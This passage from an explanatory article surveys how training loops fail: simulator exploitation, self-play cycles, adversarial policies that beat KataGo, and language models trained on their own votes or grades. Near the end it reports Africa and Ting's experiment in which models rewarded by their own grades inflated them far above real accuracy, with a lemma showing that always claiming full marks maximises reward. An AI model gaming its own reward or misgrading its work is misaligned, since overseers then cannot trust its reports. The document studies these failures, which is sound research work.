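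Jiang and colleagues avoid part of this problem by starting some runs from recorded moments just before the policy usually fails, so the simulator doesn't have to generate everything that led up to them. Without this change, average success on the two sets of tasks fell from 82.5% to 79.7%.

Another approach is to penalise uncertainty, for example by training several simulators and distrusting predictions on which they disagree. This should discourage a policy from going where recordings are scarce. But simulators trained on the same recordings may agree on a wrong prediction. The penalty can also keep the agent away from good options it has little data on, as in the hot stove effect. Ha and Schmidhuber suggest doing the opposite in the real environment by rewarding the agent for going where the simulator predicts badly, so that new recordings can improve it. An agent can do both, avoiding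 uncertain situations in simulated practice and seeking them out in reality, provided that real mistakes aren't too serious.

Retraining the simulator on the agent's real behaviour corrects errors in situations the policy has reached. An agent that exploits an error fails in reality, and the simulator then learns from the recorded failure. But the correction comes only after the failure, and the policy can meanwhile find another error. This may be why retraining improved the best results in the ten-hero game without preventing the collapses. The anchor prevented them by limiting how far the policy could move between successful real tests, though a strong anchor could also hold back real improvements.

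*Trust-Calibrated VLA Policy Post-Training with Evolving Imagination* (2026) combines several of these remedies for robots. Each time the simulator is retrained, the method replays recorded movements in it and measures how far the simulator's predictions are from what happened. If the error is large, the policy gets less simulated practice, in shorter runs. Individual clips that look unreliable also count for less. On a harder version of LIBERO, the method reached 79.7% success, 3.5 percentage points more than a similar method that retrained the simulator without these controls.

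### Where training in a simulator works well

Simulated practice can still be useful despite model exploitation. Timor and colleagues cite Dreamer 3, which learned many control tasks with the same settings, and Dreamer 4, which learned long tasks from existing recordings. Even the Doom agent, at the right temperature, beat the best published score of 820 after learning entirely inside the simulator. Recordings of random play were enough to train that simulator because the task was simple. In a harder game, an agent has to learn to play before it can reach many of the situations the simulator needs to cover.

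The advantage is clearest when real trials are scarce. Jiang and colleagues gave each method 2,500 runs in the test environment for each set of tasks. Average success rose from 40.5% to 44.6% when they trained the policy directly on those runs, and to 69.5% when they used the runs to build and retrain a simulator, then trained the policy inside it. The ten-hero policy had no such advantage, since the project used about 0.2 billion time steps of real play alongside 0.5 billion simulated ones.

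## Experiments with agents trained by playing against themselves

In self-play, an agent practises a game against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponent improves along with it. Because it plays the real game, it avoids the errors of a learned simulator. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) traces the method back to TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from 1992. AlphaGo and AlphaZero later learned superhuman play at Go, chess and shogi.

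*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) explains why an evenly matched opponent helps an agent learn. In the Elo system for rating chess players, someone rated 800 points above an opponent should win about 99% of the time. An agent with that advantage wins almost whatever it does, so it learns little from the results about which moves are better. Against a copy of itself, it wins about half the time, and a small improvement noticeably raises its win rate.

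### Why beating an earlier version need not be progress

Suppose an agent learns rock-paper-scissors by training each new version to beat the last one. Version 1 always plays rock, so version 2 learns to play paper, version 3 scissors, and version 4 rock again. Each new version beats its predecessor in every game, so an agent that measured its progress this way would see perfect success after every round of training. But version 4 is identical to version 1, and version 3 loses to version 1 every time.

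Balduzzi and colleagues call a game transitive if each player has a rating and results depend only on the difference between ratings. In a cyclic game, each player's average result against all possible opponents is zero, so a player that beats some opponents loses to others. They prove that any symmetric two-player zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

For example, suppose each round of training adds 0.1 to the agent's rating, and a rock-paper-scissors element adds or subtracts 1 depending on the opponent. Each version then beats its predecessor by 1.1, but only 0.1 of that is lasting progress. It loses by 0.8 to the version from two rounds earlier, and by less to those from five and eight rounds earlier. An agent making no lasting progress would still beat its predecessor by 1.0, so such wins are weak evidence that an agent is improving rather than going in circles.

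Testing against every earlier version reveals this cycle, but only because those versions include all three moves. In a group that plays only rock and paper, paper looks better until someone introduces scissors.

### Training against a population

In fictitious self-play, each new version trains against an equal mixture of all earlier ones. If the first version plays rock and the second plays paper, the best reply for the third is paper again, which wins half its games and draws the rest. Scissors becomes the best reply only after more versions have played paper. Over time, the three moves approach equal shares of the mixture, and an opponent can beat a player who chooses randomly in those proportions only by luck.

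Balduzzi and colleagues compared self-play with population methods on two games about dividing limited resources, where cycles are common. The population methods did much better. The best of them encouraged agents to specialise in beating particular opponents.

According to DeepMind, fictitious self-play was not enough for the video game StarCraft II. Players build armies from many kinds of unit, each strong against some units and weak against others. An agent that is good with ground units does worse when it first tries aircraft, so it stops using them and never learns to use them well. This resembles the hot stove effect, except that the agent's lack of practice also makes aircraft a worse option for it.

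*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes the remedy, a "league" of agents with different training goals. The main agents try to beat everyone and play more often against opponents that beat them. Some "exploiters" train only to beat the current main agents, while others look for weaknesses across the whole league. The researchers periodically reset the exploiters so they would find new strategies. The league produced almost 900 players in 44 days, and the final agents ranked above 99.8% of human players.

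Only part of the agents' skill came from the league. They first learned from human games, and that alone put them above 84% of players. In smaller experiments that compared training methods directly, plain self-play produced a high rating but left the agent more likely to lose to its own past versions. The league's main agents improved against test opponents that followed human strategies and took no part in training. But AlphaStar played humans anonymously, so its ranking does not measure how well it would do against someone who could study it over many games. One professional said he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

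### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

In Go, two players place stones on a board and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, learned by self-play and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent, or "adversary", solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could look up how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but it had to win with legal moves.

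The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. After the researchers added a rule to prevent this, a second adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the ring.

This second adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 "visits" per move, a measure of how much it searches ahead. At that setting, KataGo plays much better than the best humans. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

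The adversary beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, who lose to KataGo. This is the same cycle as in rock-paper-scissors. Wang and colleagues had reason not to expect it, since earlier research had argued that games like Go become more transitive as players improve.

People can use the attack too. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned it from the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time without computer help. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. Other players have used similar attacks against several other leading Go programs.

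In the games it lost to the adversary, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. It had learned to make these estimates from games against itself, where they were much more accurate.

KataGo's training games were all scored correctly under the rules of Go, so its wins were real, unlike the false successes in a faulty simulator. But its opponent in those games didn't exploit these rings of stones.

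### Attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version set to search only lightly. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

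In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and tested two more defences. For the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary to beat KataGo and training KataGo to beat that adversary. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which gradually combines information from small areas of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

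| Defence | Attack | KataGo-style program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same version | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 version | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
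| Same program | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | New ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which did not use a ring, KataGo gave up two stones for no good reason. A rule against repeating positions then stopped it from capturing a stone back. Training this adversary took 6% of the computing power used to train its target.

The defences helped. After nine rounds, the program lost only a few percent of games to all the earlier adversaries. The separate adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won 4% at 4,096. But the protection did not carry over well to new versions of the attack, even though people find the different rings about equally easy to handle.

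KataGo was therefore very confident, and easy to correct for any particular attack, but each correction helped little against the next attack. This does not establish lock-in, since changing the training did change its play. But ordinary self-play had left the weakness in place after training equivalent to more than 15,000 days on a single high-end processor.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness, because an opponent with the same strength and reasoning gives an agent little reason to explore. The vision transformer also lost, so the older type of network is a less likely cause. But neither study trained an otherwise identical program in a league, so the evidence that narrow opposition is the cause is indirect. The nine-round defence added opponents, but all of them used some form of ring attack. A larger population of opponents may not help much if they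 all test the same weakness.

### Language models that write their own problems

Language models can also practise against themselves, with one model setting problems for another to solve, or a single model doing both. The rules of Go determine the winner, but a maths question written by a model does not come with a correct answer.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using computer programs as problems. In one type of task, a model writes a short Python program and an input, and running the program gives the correct output. The same model then predicts that output and earns a reward only if it is right. As problem-setter, it earns 1 minus its success rate as solver, or nothing if it always or never succeeds. This favours hard problems that it can sometimes solve. Without any human-written problems, the method raised the average maths scores of two models by 10.9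 and 15.2 points, even though they had practised only on code.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a model's own answers to determine what counts as correct. It makes two copies of the model, a challenger that writes maths questions and a solver that answers each one ten times. The solver's most common answer is treated as correct in training, so the reward is a majority-vote reward. The challenger's reward is highest when half of the ten answers match the most common one, and the solver trains only on questions where between three and seven answers match it.

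Suppose the right answer to a question is 12, but in ten attempts the solver answers 15 five times, 12 three times, and something else twice. R-Zero would treat 15 as correct, give the challenger its maximum reward, and train the solver away from the right answer. If Python could check the answer, the three correct attempts would earn the reward instead. Under *Absolute Zero*'s rule, the problem-setter would get a reward of 0.7 for a question the solver gets right 30% of the time.

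Despite such errors, three rounds of R-Zero raised one model's average maths score by about 6.5 points. But performance later fell for every model size Huang and colleagues tested. The smallest model peaked after the first round and the largest after the third.

### How accurate the models' own answers are

VentureBeat reports that the accuracy of R-Zero's training answers, as judged by a stronger language model, fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. By then, the model was being rewarded for a wrong answer on more than a third of the questions. *AERO* (2026) tested a similar system, in which the accuracy of majority-vote answers had fallen to 35% by the fifth round. AERO's own method of correcting answers was more accurate, but its accuracy also declined.

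*AERO* attributes the decline to harder questions. Because the questions change between rounds, falling accuracy doesn't prove that the solver is getting worse. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), a model labelled questions from an unlabelled dataset, and its labels became more accurate over three rounds. Not all systems that create their own problems peak as early as R-Zero. *MM-Zero* (2026) applied the idea to models that process images, and average accuracy was still rising after five rounds.

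In *Learning What to Practice*, Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026) try to make the challenger's questions more useful. A separate language model compares the solver's failed attempts with an attempt that matched the majority answer and records the likely cause of each failure. The challenger then writes questions that target those causes. The system also drops questions where the two most common answers have similar numbers of votes. On five maths benchmarks, one model averaged 72.3% with this method and 67.8% with R-Zero.

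However, the system marks a weakness as "mastered" when the solver answers the related questions consistently, even if the answers are wrong. It could therefore stop targeting a weakness because the solver made the same mistake every time. New failures can make the system target the weakness again, but it only counts an answer as a failure if it differs from the majority answer, so a consistent mistake would not count.

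Other systems use outside information. SPICE bases its questions and answers on a large collection of documents, and *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds a small number of human examples to R-Zero's loop. In Wei and colleagues' comparison on the same maths benchmarks, the version with human examples averaged 69.7%, ahead of R-Zero, and SPICE averaged 67.9%, about level with R-Zero.

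*Absolute Zero* averaged 66.4%, slightly less than R-Zero, even though Python checked its answers. One likely reason is that it practised on code, while R-Zero practised on maths questions closer to the tests. Running a program shows whether an answer is right, but not whether the problem was worth practising. The choice of problems also matters when answers come from a vote. When Huang and colleagues removed R-Zero's penalty for writing similar questions, its average maths score fell from 49.1 to 45.8.

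## Experiments with language models rewarded for agreeing with themselves

R-Zero trained a model on its own most common answers to questions that a copy of the model had written. The same reward works on existing questions whose answers nobody has supplied, and the loop is then easier to study because the questions stay the same while the model changes. The best-known method is test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025. "Test-time" means that a model can train on the very questions it has to answer. Each round has four steps:

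1. The model answers a question several times, for example eight, with some randomness so that the answers can differ.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each attempt and finds the most common one.
3. Attempts that end in that answer get a reward of 1, and all others get 0.
4. Training makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely, and the rest less likely.

None of these steps uses the correct answer. If all eight attempts agree, each gets the average score, so the model does not change.

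Other methods reward confidence. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every possible next token a probability. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares majority voting with four confidence rewards. One is the probability of the whole response, two measure low entropy in different ways, and the fourth, self-certainty, measures how far the model's probabilities are from an even spread. All five rely on the assumption that answers the model gives often or confidently are more likely to be right.

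### Three competing answers

Suppose a question has three possible answers, and the reward for each is its probability, the chance that another attempt would agree with it. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analyse this reward as a simpler relative of the majority vote. If the probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the average reward is 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.345. The first answer's reward is 0.055 above average, so it gains the most probability. The second is 0.005 above and gains slightly, while the third is 0.095 below and loses probability. These changes are the same whichever answer is correct.

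To see where this leads, assume that each round multiplies an answer's probability by its reward divided by the average reward.

| Round | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 35.0% | 25.0% | 0.345 |
| 1 | 46.4% | 35.5% | 18.1% | 0.374 |
| 2 | 57.5% | 33.7% | 8.8% | 0.452 |
| 3 | 73.2% | 25.1% | 1.7% | 0.599 |
| 4 | 89.4% | 10.6% | 0.05% | 0.810 |
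| 5 | 98.6% | 1.4% | below 0.001% | 0.973 |

If the first answer is right, the model's accuracy on this question climbs from 40% to nearly 99%. If the second is right, accuracy rises by half a point and then falls to 1.4%. The reward nearly triples in both cases, so no one can tell from the reward which is happening.

The model also becomes harder to correct. Suppose the second answer is right, and someone replaces the model's own reward with an outside check that rewards only correct answers. The check has an effect only if at least one attempt is correct. With eight attempts, the chance of that is 97% at the start, 59% after four rounds, 10% after five and 0.16% after six.

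### Why close races end early

The first answer always wins in this calculation because the reward is its exact probability. Real training relies on a few attempts, so chance affects the result. If two answers remain and seven attempts decide each vote, an answer with a probability of 45% wins 39% of votes, so it can easily take the lead. At 20% it wins about 3% of votes, and at 5% about one in 5,000.

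Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, works out the average push towards the leading answer when there are two answers and three attempts. If the leader's probability is p, the push on the logarithm of its odds is proportional to

p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

This is 0 at 50%, rises to 0.048 at 60%, peaks at 0.096 at 79%, and falls to 0.010 at 99%. A small lead therefore grows faster as it gets bigger. Near certainty, almost all attempts agree and training hardly changes anything.

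Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate who wins such races. In their simplest model, each answer has its own adjustable score, and changing one score leaves the others alone. The runner-up's chance of winning is then the chance that a standard normal random number exceeds

g/(σ√η),

where g is the initial gap between the two leaders' scores, η is the size of each training step and σ measures the noise in the votes. The formula is exact only in the limit of very small steps. In one simulated example the runner-up won 30% of the time. By the formula, steps a quarter of the size would double g/(σ√η) and reduce this to about 15%. Smaller steps average over more votes, so luck counts for less and the initial favourite wins more often.

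In that example, 90% of the 4,000 simulated races had their last change of leader long before a typical race reached 95% certainty.

In a real network, answers share parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), so changing one answer's score also changes others. As the trailing answers lose votes, they can lower one leader's score more than the other's, so the runner-up may become more likely to win. This is why the simple formula predicted real training poorly. Hwang and colleagues measured how strongly the answers were coupled in each model before training, then simulated the competition between answers with that coupling held fixed.

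They tested these predictions on two sizes of Alibaba's open model Qwen and a small version of Meta's Llama, using 500 multiple-choice questions per model, each with ten options. In the main tests, they trained on one question at a time until one letter reached 95%. The simulations predicted the winning letter better than a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes. Their error was 0.057 to 0.084 lower on a scale where a perfect forecast scores 0 and a constant guess of 50% scores 0.25. The predicted probabilities were sometimes too extreme or too cautious, but they ranked the questions well. The answer a model will lock into is therefore largely predictable before training starts.

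The clearest evidence of lock-in comes from a further test in which sets of questions shared one model and training continued for 300 steps. In all 1,792 cases where a letter reached 95% on a question, no other letter later overtook it. If the cases were independent, this would suggest a true rate of overtaking below about 0.17%, but the questions shared a model, so the real uncertainty is larger. The answers were also single letters, and nobody has yet shown the same lock-in for long written solutions. The training left out common additions, such as a penalty for moving away from the original model.

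He et al. prove that a model trained by majority vote converges on its initial majority answer, but their proof assumes that the majority never changes, so it can't be used to work out how often that answer wins. In an experiment with an entropy-based reward, they trained a small model on 25 maths problems, one at a time. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the answer the model already preferred, right or wrong. On the other three, the preferred answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

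### Early gains and later decline

Training on many questions at once often starts well. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems, once rewarding answers that matched the model's own majority vote and once rewarding correct answers. On three sets of competition problems, the majority-vote model was at first at least as accurate as the other. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising.

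They varied four training settings for each of the five rewards, and performance eventually declined with nearly every combination. Even the most stable settings they could find for majority voting failed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. The entropy rewards led to repetitive text, which is easy to predict. Performance declined most slowly with majority voting and self-certainty.

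The results also depended on the starting model. Under majority-vote training, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from worked reasoning, still received correct rewards more than 80% of the time at the end of the run. The rate dropped almost to zero by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and by step 40 for Llama-3.1-8B. He et al. regard the eventual decline as a basic limit of these rewards, although the DeepSeek model's run ended without such a decline.

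Rahman, Shen and colleagues found less benefit in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026). They trained several Qwen and Llama models on 1,024 questions each. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra training in maths, made lasting gains from majority votes. Rewarding self-certainty failed in every setting. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions for a while, but after about 500 steps it was converging on a single output. A model that gives the same answer to every question always agrees with itself, so it earns the full reward.

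A model can also become more accurate on average while solving fewer distinct problems. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards and tested it on six sets of maths problems.

| Reward used in training | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 25.7% | 54.8% |
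| Each answer's share of the attempts | 27.1% | 31.6% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Self-certainty | 33.7% | 48.3% |
| Correct answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |

The reward from the three-answer example, shown in the second row, barely raised average accuracy and reduced the share of problems the model could solve at all by more than a third. Majority voting raised average accuracy by 7.3 points but lowered that share by 7.7 points. Training on correct answers raised average accuracy without lowering the share.

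### Measuring the feedback

Tan and colleagues measure three properties of a reward. One is reward noise, the average difference between the reward an attempt gets and the reward it should get. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer in nine of 16 attempts, the right answer in five, and other wrong answers in two. Majority voting rewards the nine wrong attempts and gives no reward to the five correct ones, so the noise is 14/16, or 0.875. When the majority answer is right, the noise is zero.

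The second property, self-feedback bias, is how closely the reward follows the model's own answers. It equals 1 minus the average difference between the reward used in training and the reward the model would have given itself. For plain majority voting, these two rewards are identical, so the value is always 1. The last property is whether the reward errs more by rewarding wrong answers or by failing to reward right ones.

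To separate the effects, Tan and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic with correct rewards, then introduced each kind of error into the rewards. More noise slowed learning and lowered final accuracy, and enough noise made training fail. At a fixed noise level, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones. Strong self-feedback raised final accuracy when the majority answer was right and reinforced the mistake when it was wrong.

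Self-feedback amplifies the model's existing preferences, so it is not harmful in itself. But in ordinary training on its own votes, the model's rewards became noisier over time, and a growing share of the errors rewarded wrong answers.

### Why more questions can make it worse

Training on more data can make a model less reliable when the reward comes from a majority vote, although more data usually helps. He et al. ran the same number of training steps on sets of between 32 and 16,384 problems. Training was stable on sets of 32 and 128, but on sets of 512 or more, reward rose while accuracy fell. They repeated the three smallest sizes with three random starts each, and training failed in all three runs with 512 problems and in none with 32.

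He and colleagues suggest that training on a small set of problems lets the model memorise a few answers without changing its general behaviour. After 600 steps, the model trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far from the original model as the one trained on 32.

Ding's explanation is that questions influence each other through shared parameters. Every question updates the parameters that affect all answers in the same way, for example by favouring a particular number, while parameters that matter for only one question change only when training reaches that question. With 32 problems and 32 per step, the model sees each problem 600 times in 600 steps, so it soon settles on an answer to each. With 16,384 problems, it sees each about once in the same number of steps.

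Training amplifies any shared push on questions that are still undecided. If something nudges all answers towards 7, the votes shift towards 7, and training on those votes nudges the answers further, because, as in the formula above, the push towards the leading answer grows with its lead until its share reaches 79%. The push then shrinks, and a small shared nudge has little effect on settled questions. In a larger set, questions stay undecided for longer, so the shared preference has more time to take over.

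In Ding's simplified model, with two possible answers per question, collapse onto one answer for all questions becomes likely above about

N = 2.6/(λ² × ln(0.096/F)).

Here λ is the strength of the shared influence and F is the initial push, p(1 − p)(2p − 1). With λ = 0.1 and an initial preference of 62% on each question, the formula gives about 500 questions, and simulations gave 536. At 73%, the formula gives about 4,500. If every question starts above 79%, this kind of collapse never occurs in the model, however many questions there are.

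Ding then trained a small network, far simpler than a language model, to judge which of two groups of three digits has the larger sum. Collapse became more common when there were more training problems or the starting model was less certain. A version built without the shared influence never collapsed, and adding the influence back caused collapse again. This is good evidence that the mechanism can cause collapse, but the theory did not reliably predict which networks would collapse. In one case it put the initial risk at practically zero, but 17 of 42 runs collapsed.

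Language models show similar coupling between questions. When Hwang and Hwang trained one model on 64 multiple-choice questions, it ended up choosing the same letter for most of them. In Hwang and colleagues' sets of 64, the model settled on the answer it initially favoured for 68% of questions, compared with 83% when a separate model was trained on each question. Coupling can thus overturn an initial favourite before the model locks in an answer, but it pushes the model towards whatever it favours on the other questions, which may be wrong.

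### How wrong votes can still help

Training on a small set of problems can be useful as well as safe. He et al. trained a model on the 40 problems of a maths competition, using only its own votes. Its accuracy on those problems rose and then held steady, and it also improved on problems from a harder competition that it had not trained on.

The researchers then trained the model on 32 problems for which the votes should have been harmful, because its majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, the majority answer was still wrong on all 32, and the model's wrong answers were becoming more consistent. Even so, its accuracy improved on two other sets of problems.

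One explanation of why wrong votes need not ruin training is that errors on different questions partly cancel. Hwang and colleagues attribute this explanation to Wilson and colleagues (2026). As an invented example, suppose that six of ten questions have right votes and four have wrong ones. Each right vote moves the model one unit in the same useful direction, such as towards careful arithmetic, and each wrong vote moves it one unit at right angles to all the other moves. The right votes add up to six units, but the wrong ones add up to only √4 = 2. If all four wrong votes push the same way, they add up to four units, and if such errors become the majority, they outweigh the right votes. Ding's shared preference for one answer is this kind of consistent error.

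Cancellation can't fully explain the 32 problems, because there were almost no right votes to add up. He and colleagues suggest that training makes the model more decisive in general, which helps on any other problem where its favourite answer is right. In a smaller test, they trained the model on six problems, one at a time, with rewards that mostly favoured wrong answers. Each time, it went from wrong to right on two other problems. Early training may instead mostly teach the model to put its answers in the required format, as earlier work cited by He and colleagues suggests. Under either explanation, the model can improve on other problems while remaining locked into its errors on the training problems.

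### Keeping rare answers alive

Once the correct answer has disappeared from the attempts, neither a vote nor an outside check can find it. One remedy is therefore to pay the model a bonus for rare answers. Hwang and Hwang give each attempt an extra reward of

c × ln(G/n),

where G is the number of attempts, n is how many of them gave the same answer, and c sets the size of the bonus.

Suppose seven of eight attempts agree and the bonus weight c is 0.6. Each of the seven gets 1 for matching the majority and a bonus of 0.08, for a total of 1.08. The eighth gets only the bonus, which is 1.25 for its rarer answer, so training makes that answer more likely. A lone dissenting attempt earns more than the others whenever c exceeds 1/ln(G − 1), where G is the number of attempts. For eight attempts, that threshold is 0.514.

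The bonus was tested with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 maths problems, chosen so that the model's most common answer at the start was wrong on half of them. After 200 training steps without the bonus, a single answer made up at least 95% of the attempts on 66% to 79% of the problems that had been open at the start. With a bonus of 0.6, this happened on at most 2% of them in each of the six runs.

| | Original model | Majority vote | Majority vote with bonus |
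|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on a single attempt | 35.4% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| At least one of 32 attempts correct | not reported | 56.1% | 71.0% |
| Correct after a separate model picks from 32 attempts | 60.3% | 52.6% | 56.9% |

The bonus helps someone who has a way to recognise good solutions, but someone who needs a single answer is better off without it. In the last row, a separate model trained to judge reasoning picked one solution from 32, and with its help the untrained model beat both trained ones. On these problems, for anyone who could check solutions, the loss of good solutions from training on votes outweighed the benefit.

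The usual training algorithm divides each group's rewards by how much they vary. When the same bonus was added after this division, it was too weak, and all five runs collapsed. In theory, a bonus added at that point has to be about 2.7 times as large. Sampling with more randomness doesn't help in Hwang and Hwang's simplified model, because it changes only how fast the answers collapse.

### Why exploration alone cannot correct a wrong majority

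A bonus for rare answers rewards rare mistakes as much as rare correct answers. Hwang and Hwang prove that on a single question, ignoring sampling noise, any method that treats all answers alike preserves the order of their probabilities. Exploration therefore determines whether and how strongly the model commits to an answer, but not which answer it commits to. For example, if three answers start with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the first remains more likely than the second whatever the size of the bonus.

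The same holds for a term that pulls the model towards giving every answer equally often. In the simplified model with ten answers and the reward from the three-answer example, a pull weaker than 0.10 always leads to collapse, and a pull stronger than 0.28 always leads to an even spread. Between those values, the outcome depends on how concentrated the answers are at the start.

A strong enough pull can also reverse a collapse that has already happened. Hwang and Hwang gradually strengthened the pull on a collapsed language model that answered multiple-choice questions. In all four runs, the model's answers spread out again close to the strength the theory predicted. Lock-in under the original reward was therefore reversible once the reward changed. However, the change only removed the model's preference for the wrong letter and did not steer it towards the right one.

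Ding tried something similar in the small digit-sum network, adding a bonus for using both possible answers equally often across questions. The network stopped giving the same answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance. Its answers were balanced but followed a pattern unrelated to the sums.

### Votes from more than one model

Tan and colleagues weaken the self-confirming loop by training two versions of a model on different questions and pooling their votes. When the combined vote is close, less popular answers get partial credit, and training leaves out some of the attempts most likely to have misleading rewards. The researchers merge the two versions into one model at the end.

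This model averaged 37.5% on the six sets of maths problems, compared with 33.0% for plain majority voting and 38.9% for training on correct answers. It solved 52.8% of problems at least once in eight attempts, slightly fewer than the original model did. The rewards depended less on each version's own confidence, mainly where that confidence was misplaced.

The second version is only a partial outside check, since two similar models can make the same mistake. When the combined majority was wrong, selecting attempts reduced the reward noise from 65.5% to 50.5%, so about half of the reward signal was still incorrect.

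Training a model on worked examples before it learns from its own votes can also help. Rahman and colleagues trained two versions of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 43,500 maths questions with verified answers, one using full worked reasoning and the other using only the final solutions. Majority-vote training then improved the version trained on the reasoning. The other version didn't improve much, even after extra training on a large collection of mathematical text. The reasoning examples are information from outside the loop, supplied before it starts.

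### Checking answers from outside

An outside check makes the reward depend on whether an answer is correct rather than how popular it is. In the three-answer example, suppose the second answer is right and a checker gives it a reward of 1 and the others 0. The average reward is then 0.35. The second answer scores 0.65 above the average and the other two score 0.35 below it, so the second becomes more likely even though it wasn't the most common at the start.

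The clearest evidence comes from Tan and colleagues' runs that differed only in the reward. Their model gained 13.2 points in average accuracy when rewarded for correct answers, almost twice as much as when rewarded for matching the majority vote. In their paper, He and colleagues also argue for external checks, such as running a program or verifying a formal proof, because these stay equally reliable as the model changes. Their experiment is weaker support for this because the model checked its own arithmetic.

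The answers used to check a model need not all be correct. Rahman and colleagues trained models on questions with known answers, then replaced some of those answers with the model's own most common wrong answer, so that it was rewarded for some of its mistakes. With up to 30% replaced, most models did almost as well as with all the correct answers. On maths and science, the Qwen models kept improving with 70% replaced. Llama models, and a Qwen model working on unfamiliar puzzles about graphs, got clearly worse once half of the answers were wrong. In the maths runs, Llama's reward rose almost equally fast however many of the answers were wrong, so researchers could not have told from the reward that the model was learning its own mistakes.

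## Experiments with language models that judge their own work

A majority vote rewards a language model for repeating itself. A model can also judge a single piece of its own work, by grading it or deciding whether it is correct. Developers use these judgements as training rewards and in loops that revise the model's output without changing the model.

### When the model's grade is its reward

Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit sums, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each run had 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary, and the other answers as right or wrong. Llama graded its own summaries at about 0.95 when their accuracy was near 0.05.

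This outside score was the reward in both the control and honest conditions, but in the honest condition the model also graded each of its answers from 0 to 1. In the selfgrade condition, the model's own grade was the reward. The honest and selfgrade conditions used the same instructions, so any difference between them comes from using the grade as the reward, not from asking the model for it.

Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy, was about 0.92 on summaries when the models were rewarded for the grade and about 0.55 when they were not, so more than half of it occurred without the incentive. Part of the 0.55 may come from measuring accuracy with ROUGE, which gives a low score to a good summary that uses different words from the reference. This affects both conditions, so the difference of about 0.37 is a better guide to what the incentive added. On film reviews, inflation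 was only about 0.20 with the incentive. Without it, the models did not noticeably overrate themselves on reviews or sums.

The training method explains how summaries could stay so poor. Each update changed the answer and the grade together, so a bad summary followed by a grade of 1 gained as much probability as a good one with the same grade. The size of an update depended on how far the reward was from its recent average. Once nearly every grade is close to 1, updates are too small to move the model much in any direction, including back towards good summaries. This could plausibly lock the model into writing poor summaries, but the experiment did not test that, for instance by making accuracy the reward again afterwards.

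Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on the sums while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat good work and high grades as two separate sources of reward. But accuracy was not rewarded in this condition, so a simpler explanation is that Mistral could already add and the training did little to change that.

Their lemma compares two plans. Suppose full marks give a reward of 1 at every step, honest work gives at most r, which is less than 1, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before. Always taking full marks is worth

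1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ),

which is the most that any plan can earn. Working honestly once and then taking full marks is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ), so it loses at least 1 − r. With γ = 0.9 and r = 0.6, the plans are worth 10 and at most 9.6.

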